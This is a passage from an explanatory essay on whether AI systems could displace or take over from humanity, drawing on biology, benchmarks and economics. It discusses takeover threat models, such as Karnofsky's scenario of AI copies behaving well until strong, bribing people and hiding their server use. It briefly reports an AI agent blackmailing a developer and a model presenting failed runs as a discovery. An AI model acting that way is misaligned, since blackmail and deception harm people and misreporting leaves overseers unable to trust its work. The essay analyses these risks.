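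The comparison shows only the scale, because people and machines mostly use different kinds of energy. Data centres can't use the energy in food. People and machines can still compete indirectly, for example when a solar farm is built on farmland. People also use far more energy for heating, transport and industry than their bodies need.

Robots themselves use very little energy so far. If all 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 ran nonstop at 460 watts, they would use less than 0.1 TWh a year. A billion running the same way would use about 4,000 TWh a year, more than half the energy used by all human bodies, not counting any data centres helping to control them.

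Binder doubts that a shortage of energy or minerals would stop the growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, and he estimates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. He expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take longer, about four years, because the industry is already large and needs expensive equipment. Robots could multiply faster than that only while they used a small share of the electricity.

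## Whether machines would have to match human intelligence first

Machines that could power and repair themselves would remain under human control if people could always outwit them. People who make the popular argument therefore assume that machines must first become at least as intelligent as people. Some biologists reject this assumption, because parasites harm hosts that are far more intelligent than they are. Other people argue that machines of roughly human ability would be enough if there were hundreds of millions of them. Others believe that only a superior intelligence could displace people, since intelligence gave people their power over other animals.

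### Parasites and viruses

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research uses the rabies virus as an example of how one organism can manipulate and harm another without being more intelligent. The virus has only five genes. It usually enters the body through a bite, travels along the nerves to the brain and then collects in the saliva. Many infected animals become aggressive and bite others, which spreads the virus. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, and it kills about 59,000 people a year. The lancet liver fluke is a similar case. It makes infected ants climb blades of grass, where grazing animals may eat them.

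Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Boudry disagrees with them about much else but shares this view. Writing in Quillette, he calls human-level intelligence a "somewhat arbitrary threshold" and thinks the debate about AI risk focuses on it too much. He also points out that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Being much cleverer than something that copies itself does not guarantee that we can get rid of it.

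But doing great harm is different from holding power. A plague could empty a city without leaving anyone in charge of it. Rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year, but it doesn't control how the rest of us live. People have had a vaccine since 1885, and vaccinating dogs has removed the main source of human infection from large parts of the world. The virus can mutate, but it can't learn about a vaccination campaign and plan around it. A takeover would require that ability, which parasites lack.

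So parasites are good evidence that a fairly stupid AI could do enormous damage, but not that it could rule. Müller and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't rely on parasites. In their reply to Boudry, they say that deception "creates leverage over humans", especially when an AI system can also act for itself, and they cite a report of an AI agent that blackmailed a developer. A blackmailer doesn't have to be cleverer than the victim, as long as it knows something the victim wants to hide. Still, controlling a government for years is much harder than controlling one frightened person for a week, because it would take planning and a good understanding of how a wide range of people will react.

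### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that machines no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and asks how many copies of it could run.

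The answer depends on how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that produced the model could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

or about 317 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies also wouldn't sleep. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 317 million copies running nonstop would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time workers.

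Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he set the computing power needed to run a copy at about a tenth of her central estimate. Changing only that figure to her estimate would reduce the number of copies to 32 million. He notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a higher number than his, because its estimate of the computing power needed for training is also much higher.

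Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a newer estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Based on the size of data centres projected for about 2027, he expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 300 million at human speed, which is close to Karnofsky's number. At ten times human speed, they would match only 30 million. Amodei acknowledges that slow software might hold the copies back, as might the physical world, where a chemical reaction takes just as long however fast the chemist thinks.

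A million copies may also be less useful than a million people. If ten copies each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all fail for the same reason, ten copies do no better than one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran one to three models in a million copies, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was warning about concentrated power, but ten minds also have fewer ideas than ten million. Copies of one model may cooperate easily, however, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

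Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the copies by switching off servers, because the copies could behave well until they were strong enough to act together, just as rebels usually avoid attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile, they could bribe or threaten people into renting servers and property for them, or disguise their use of a company's servers as the company's own work. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Limiting the number of copies might not help much either, because an escaped AI could copy itself onto all the computers people had left unused.

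This reply is more convincing for a future in which AI already runs much of the economy than for 2026, when large models need specialised data centres that are hard to hide. It also assumes that AI systems worldwide would work together against people, including the systems people relied on for protection. Karnofsky states this assumption and leaves the reasons for it to other posts. His argument shows that large numbers could make up for a lack of superior intelligence, but not that the machines would have any reason to attack.

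### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used gorillas to explain the danger of superior intelligence. Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep their power in a world with machines more intelligent than they are.

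Human power over gorillas illustrates how superior intelligence can be enough to gain power over another species, but it doesn't show that superior intelligence is necessary. Only one species has ever gained so much control over the others, and in human history one group has often come to rule another that was just as intelligent. In 1521 Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital with fewer than a thousand Spanish soldiers, tens of thousands of local allies and better weapons. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population, and the Spaniards took power after the capture.

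Individual intelligence doesn't fully explain human power over animals either. Human brains have been about their present size for at least 100,000 years, and for most of that time people were fairly rare animals with stone tools. Since then, both their numbers and the knowledge each generation passes on have grown. Even capable people can do badly without the right knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They had been eating nardoo, a local fern, apparently without the preparation that makes it safe.

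If people owe their power to this collective intelligence, the important comparison is between all the machines and all of humanity, not between one machine and one person. This makes Karnofsky's scenario more plausible, because a group of machines could outdo human institutions even if none of them was smarter than a good engineer. The machines would also start with much of the knowledge people have written down. But people have computers and obedient AI systems too, so rebellious machines would have to outdo people and those systems combined. Karnofsky's assumption leaves open whether the obedient systems would stay obedient.

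### Why there is no single line to cross

AI systems are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, although people often speak of AI "reaching human level" as if intelligence were a single quantity. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls this unevenness "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his blog One Useful Thing, he writes that Anthropic's latest model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

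Mollick gave the model, Claude Fable 5.2, a tiny keyboard with no public instructions for programming it. The model worked out how to control its lights and joystick and wrote six games for it, all on the first attempt. He also asked the model for an original research paper. It found a clever way to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company, and Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything.

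An AI with uneven abilities could do great harm with one very strong ability, but to stay in power it would need to be at least competent at many things. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws. An AI that was superb at hacking but bad at noticing its own mistakes might be able to shut down an electricity grid but not run one.

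### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, which times how long people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in about three years.

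METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and b at 1, for illustration, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
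|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 36 hours | 25% |

On this curve, anyone who needed 99% reliability could trust the model only with tasks of about seven minutes, so a "12-hour horizon" doesn't mean you can leave the model alone for 12 hours and rely on the result.

The numbers are also uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and too few harder ones remained to show where it would fail. The scale may also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to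 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check but did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

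Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even if this explained a tenfold difference, the estimates would still be three or four times too long.

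### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something new. The player gets a simple computer game with no instructions and has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra got two different scores on the same day, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard "harness", the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. OpenAI quotes the higher figure and says the model "saturates" the test.

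The lower score is fairer for comparing models, since they can all use the standard harness. For judging danger, the higher score matters at least as much, because anyone who sets up an AI agent can choose the software around it. By either score, models improved enormously in half a year at a kind of problem they had failed at before. But the games give quick and clear feedback, which a company choosing a new product or a government planning a war doesn't get.

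### Real jobs

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and jewellery designs, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each AI system's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Progress has been fast, but Claude Fable 5 still failed on about five projects out of six, even with up to 24 hours for each one.

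On this test, the tasks that take people longest are not the hardest for AI. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A single time horizon makes little sense for such varied work, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate one.

It also tried an AI judge in place of the human judges. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and provide a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this.

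Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards expected of an employee. This still counts as failing, because a person would have to find and correct the rest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

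Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. Even a high score on such tests would not mean that AI could do a whole job from start to finish, because the tasks in tests like the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

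### Can language models get there?

Yann LeCun thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path". One of his reasons is that text contains too little information about the physical world. In talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model.

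LeCun has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong, a 5,000-word answer would have less than a 1% chance of being right. This argument fails if the model can correct its mistakes, and today's agents often can. An agent that writes a program, runs it and sees an error message can fix the error, which is one reason models can now finish tasks that take people hours.

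Recent progress also counts against the idea that language models are about to stall. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

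LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Robots still lack much of the dexterity that children acquire by handling things, and training on more text is unlikely to give it to them. But text-only systems are no longer the right comparison, because developers also train models on images and let them learn by trial and error in software. LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, and he is working on systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. If he is right about language models, the machines that match human intelligence will be of a different kind and may take longer to develop.

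## Whether fitter machines would displace people

Even if machines eventually surpass people at everything, they would not necessarily take over. As with Lewontin's bacteria, a fitter population need not push out a less fit one unless some resource runs short, a condition the popular argument leaves out.

### Niches and competitive exclusion

A species' niche is what it consumes, where it lives and what conditions it can stand. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same way can't live together indefinitely. If one has even a slight advantage, it eventually replaces the other, unless the other moves into a different niche. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause fed the same food to two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. Each thrived alone, but when he put them together, one died out. He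 then paired the losing species with a third, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, and both survived.

When species compete for a scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it usually wins, and it may not be the stronger or cleverer one. Two species can coexist if two resources are scarce and each species copes better than the other with a shortage of a different resource.

People and machines have very different niches. People need food, clean water, breathable air and mild temperatures. Machines need electricity, metals and cooling, and many could work in places where people would die. Their needs overlap mainly in land, energy and fresh water, so machines could displace people but would not necessarily do so.

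### A model of two competing populations

Ecologists describe this kind of competition with a pair of equations. Here H is the number of people and M the number of machines, both in billions:

dH/dt = r₁H(1 − (H + aM)/K₁)

dM/dt = r₂M(1 − (M + bH)/K₂)

The left sides are the rates at which the two populations change. K₁ is the number of people the world could support without machines, and K₂ is the number of machines it could support without people. r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each population grows when it has plenty of room. The number a is how much of one person's room each machine takes up, and b is how much of one machine's room each person takes up.

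Suppose K₁ is 10, K₂ is 100 and b is 1. Once both populations have stopped changing, H + aM = 10 and M + H = 100, which gives

H = (10 − 100a) / (1 − a)

if the answer is above zero. The result depends heavily on a:

| a | What it means | People (billions) | Machines (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | Fifty machines make room for one more person | 11.8 | 88.2 |
| 0 | Machines use nothing that people need | 10 | 90 |
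| 0.05 | Twenty machines take up one person's room | 5.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.2 | Five machines take up one person's room | 0 | 100 |

People die out once a reaches 0.1, because 100 billion machines then take up all the room for 10 billion people. Adding more machines can have the same effect as each machine taking up more room. If a stayed at 0.05 but the world could support 200 billion machines, they would also leave no room for people.

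The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in this condition. Machines that double every week reach their limit sooner than machines that double every ten years, but the final numbers are the same. Growth rates could affect the result only if people also took up much of the machines' room, with b above 10. So fast copying, which Hendrycks stresses, does not by itself decide who survives, though it does affect how much time people have to react. With a at 0.2 and r₁ at 1% a year, the human population would shrink by only 1–2% a year even after the machines had reached their limit.

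The model leaves out law, ownership and foresight. Unlike *Paramecium*, people can ration resources, for example by limiting how much land or water data centres use, which lowers *a*. People who own machines can also use them to grow food, as farmers do with tractors, which can make *a* negative. Shortages that build up over decades give people time to respond, provided they still have the power to. The model also assumes that machines could keep running without people, but they still depend on people for parts and repairs.

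### Hendrycks's comparison of humans and AI

Hendrycks compares the abilities of humans and AI and concludes that AI will be fitter. He writes that a person can maintain only about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas an AI might maintain millions with other AIs. An AI could read all the books on a subject and remember almost everything in them. It could also rewrite its own code, changing as much in hours as a biological species does in hundreds of thousands of years. He adds that programs tend to overtake people soon after matching them, as they did at the board game Go.

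We can't infer the value of a from any of these abilities. Having a million friends, for example, doesn't make an AI consume more of people's food. Abilities matter in the model indirectly, because a machine that negotiates or plans better than people could gain control of land and energy that people need. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on whether people would let machines own or control these resources, which we can't determine by comparing abilities.

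He also treats automation as a sign that natural selection is favouring AI over humans. But machines can take over tasks without reducing the number of people. Over the last two centuries, machines have taken over most farm work in rich countries, while the world's population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many models he could have used. Cowen suggested two things that a model of Hendrycks's claim should include.

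One reason to doubt that fitter machines would displace people is that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so Cowen doubts that customers will choose ruthless machines. He allows that this may vary with the setting and wonders whether financial software would be the exception.

A model with this feature would still have to include costs that fall on other people. Suppose a machine earns its owner $100 a day but raises a million other people's food and electricity bills by a total of $200 a day. The owner is pleased and buys another, while each of the others loses a fiftieth of a cent a day, which is too little to notice. If enough owners do the same, a can rise even though every owner is pleased with their machines.

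Cowen also suggests that people could use "principal-agent" contracts, which make it worthwhile for an agent to do what its employer wants even when the employer can't watch. Suppose a job brings in $100 if the agent is careful and $60 if it isn't, and being careful takes $10 worth of effort. An agent on a fixed wage saves $10 by being careless. If the agent instead pays the employer $70 and keeps whatever the job brings in, it gains $20 by being careful and loses $10 by being careless.

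This works best with an agent that doesn't mind risk. An agent that dislikes risk would want the owner to share any losses, which weakens its reason to be careful. Cowen therefore expects it to shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. He adds that if machines shirked completely, people might stop investing in them. Like reciprocity, such contracts work only while people control something the machine wants.

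### Comparative advantage

Economists have another reason to doubt that better machines would leave people with nothing to do. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine gives up five reports for each meal, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person sells each meal for two reports, an hour of cooking brings in four reports instead of the one the person could have written. The machine's owner also gains, getting each meal for two reports instead of giving up five.

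The theory doesn't cover whether the person can earn enough to live on. The machine can cook two meals in six minutes, so nobody will pay a person more for an hour of cooking than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour, or $10 in a ten-hour day. If the price of machine time falls to $1 an hour, the most the person can earn in that day is $1. Someone who needs $8 a day for food and shelter could survive on $10 but not on $1.

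Wages therefore depend heavily on how plentiful machines become. If computing power stays so scarce that machine time costs $1,000 an hour, the same person could earn up to $100 an hour, because the machines would be used for more valuable work than cooking. If people can keep building more machines cheaply, wages for any work that machines can do will tend to fall towards the cost of running them.

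Machines could displace people gradually or suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ people and AI, includes both possibilities. When firms use both, improvements in AI can gradually reduce the human share of each firm's work. When some firms employ only people and others use only machines, the human firms can survive for a while as the machines improve, then disappear once production by AI becomes cheaper, so a period of few job losses would not show that workers in an industry were safe.

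### The comparison with horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do useful work after tractors and lorries spread, but that work was no longer worth the price of their feed and stabling, so farmers stopped breeding working horses. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that human labour could lose its importance in the same way.

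The comparison with horses works well for wages but poorly for survival. Farmers decided how many horses were born, and horses couldn't vote or own the tractors that replaced them. A farmer who owned a tractor grew richer when it took over his work. However, most people own few assets that earn an income, and for them the comparison would be closer if wages collapsed and the machines' owners kept all the profits. Some customers will also pay for a human performer even when a machine performs better, much as people still keep horses for pleasure and watch other people play chess.

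### What has happened to jobs so far

Firms have been adopting AI quickly, but most were not using it in 2026. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). These figures don't measure displacement, since a firm can use AI without replacing anyone.

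The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". The cause is in dispute. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt beginning programmers even without AI. The gap also doesn't measure how many jobs the economy has lost, since some young people may have found work in other occupations.

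If AI is partly responsible, these young people may be losing out to older colleagues who use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous machines. For example, a senior lawyer with an AI assistant may no longer need a junior to draft contracts. The study warns that such teams could win because they are efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than work done by people alone.

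### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling or AI systems coordinating to seize power. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and make deliberate choices as consumers, but more because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and let them vote. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

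These protections would weaken if machines did most of the work and spread most of the ideas. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example of an idea spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called "Sydney". Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing was used to train later models, and a few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm in this case was small.

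Competition would encourage firms to hand decisions to AI, and two other pressures could strengthen that incentive. Employers pay payroll taxes on human workers and must follow rules on wages and safety, but few such taxes or rules apply to AI. Students may also avoid professions that they expect machines to take over. The resulting shortage of trained people would push firms to use machines, even if the machines were not quite good enough.

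The outcome could be milder or harsher. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable or even grow richer, while machines make a growing share of the decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This second form resembles competitive exclusion, but it happens through prices. Rising wages could be a misleading early sign. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time as machines take over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

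The weakest step in the argument is the one from lost wages to lost influence. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that someone must own the machines, and by default that will be people. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. If machines replace all the workers and output grows tenfold, owners receive all 1,000 units. A 10% tax would then raise 100, more than the 60 that workers used to earn. Governments could also tax any wages that AI systems earned.

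In this example there is clearly enough money for everyone to live on, though land could still become expensive. People would get that money only if those in power shared it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, because a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship, and most of its people stayed poor after oil made its rulers rich. These cases suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal, although Norway, unlike a fully automated country, still needs its citizens' work.

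The Alignment Forum post concludes that a small group of owners, executives and officials would probably keep power while everyone else lost it. It guesses that all humans losing power to AI that mostly does what people want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The post also tries to make the strongest opposing case, in which hundreds of companies compete to sell AI that flatters and subtly manipulates its users. Many people come to believe that AI systems have a right to pursue their own projects, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. The minority who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

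Cowen is more optimistic. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to remain decentralised, with many human owners. He points out that a lone person has almost no power against the rest of society, yet society rarely unites against anyone except criminals. He sees no reason why AI systems would collude against humans when AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude with each other.

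The point about ownership is a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues, but the point about collusion is less serious. Drivers cause traffic jams without conspiring, and tractors replaced working horses without any conspiracy. A lone person also benefits from protections that everyone else wants, such as laws against theft, but machines that held most of the power might not need those protections.

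Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises scenarios of this kind for including processes that make the loss of control worse but none that would slow it down. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, as they have over other technologies. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The belief that AI is about to take over could similarly cause a political upheaval before any machine was capable of taking over.

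Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They argue that companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that they describe a society with surprisingly little conflict. Workers can put pressure on an employer by striking only while the employer still needs them, so people who want a say in how machines are used have the most leverage before the machines can replace them.

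### Could people and machines merge?

Competition may be the wrong model if people and machines evolve together. Biologists call it a "major transition in individuality" when separate living things become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. Animals evolved from single cells in this way. Much earlier, one microbe took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in our cells.

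In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) argues that people and their AI devices could make such a transition. Rainey explains that the pair would have to meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit, so children would have to inherit the combination. People already reproduce, so only a rule for passing on the AI is missing. A law could require parents to copy the contents of their devices to a new device for each child.

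An outside rule of this kind can change how the partners evolve, as an experiment with bacteria in Rainey's paper illustrates. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 of the communities and used each one to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green bacteria took over everywhere because they grew faster. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, both kinds were still present after 35 rounds. Selection among communities overcame the green bacteria's advantage, but only because the researchers kept enforcing the rule. Rainey expects partners under such a rule to evolve a dependence on each other that would eventually make the rule unnecessary.

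Today's AI doesn't meet the condition for heredity. When a company updates an assistant, millions of families receive the same new version, which removes many of the differences that their children would have inherited. Selection among families would also be slow, because ten human generations take about 250 years, while developers now release new models every few months. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's paper, calls this line of enquiry "more speculative than previous lines". Even if the pair did evolve as a unit, it might not think as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question.

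Businesses that use AI might begin to evolve by natural selection sooner. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that firms differ and compete but don't normally have offspring. If a firm's knowledge, routines and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could then favour the combinations of people and AI with the most successful copies. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep the people who go along with the AI's routines.

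A merger would not guarantee people an equal part in the new individual. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and the cell's nucleus took control. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, even though they created AI, because selection does not favor a partner for having come first. Mitochondria have been very successful by number of copies, with hundreds or thousands in many human cells, but they can no longer live on their own.
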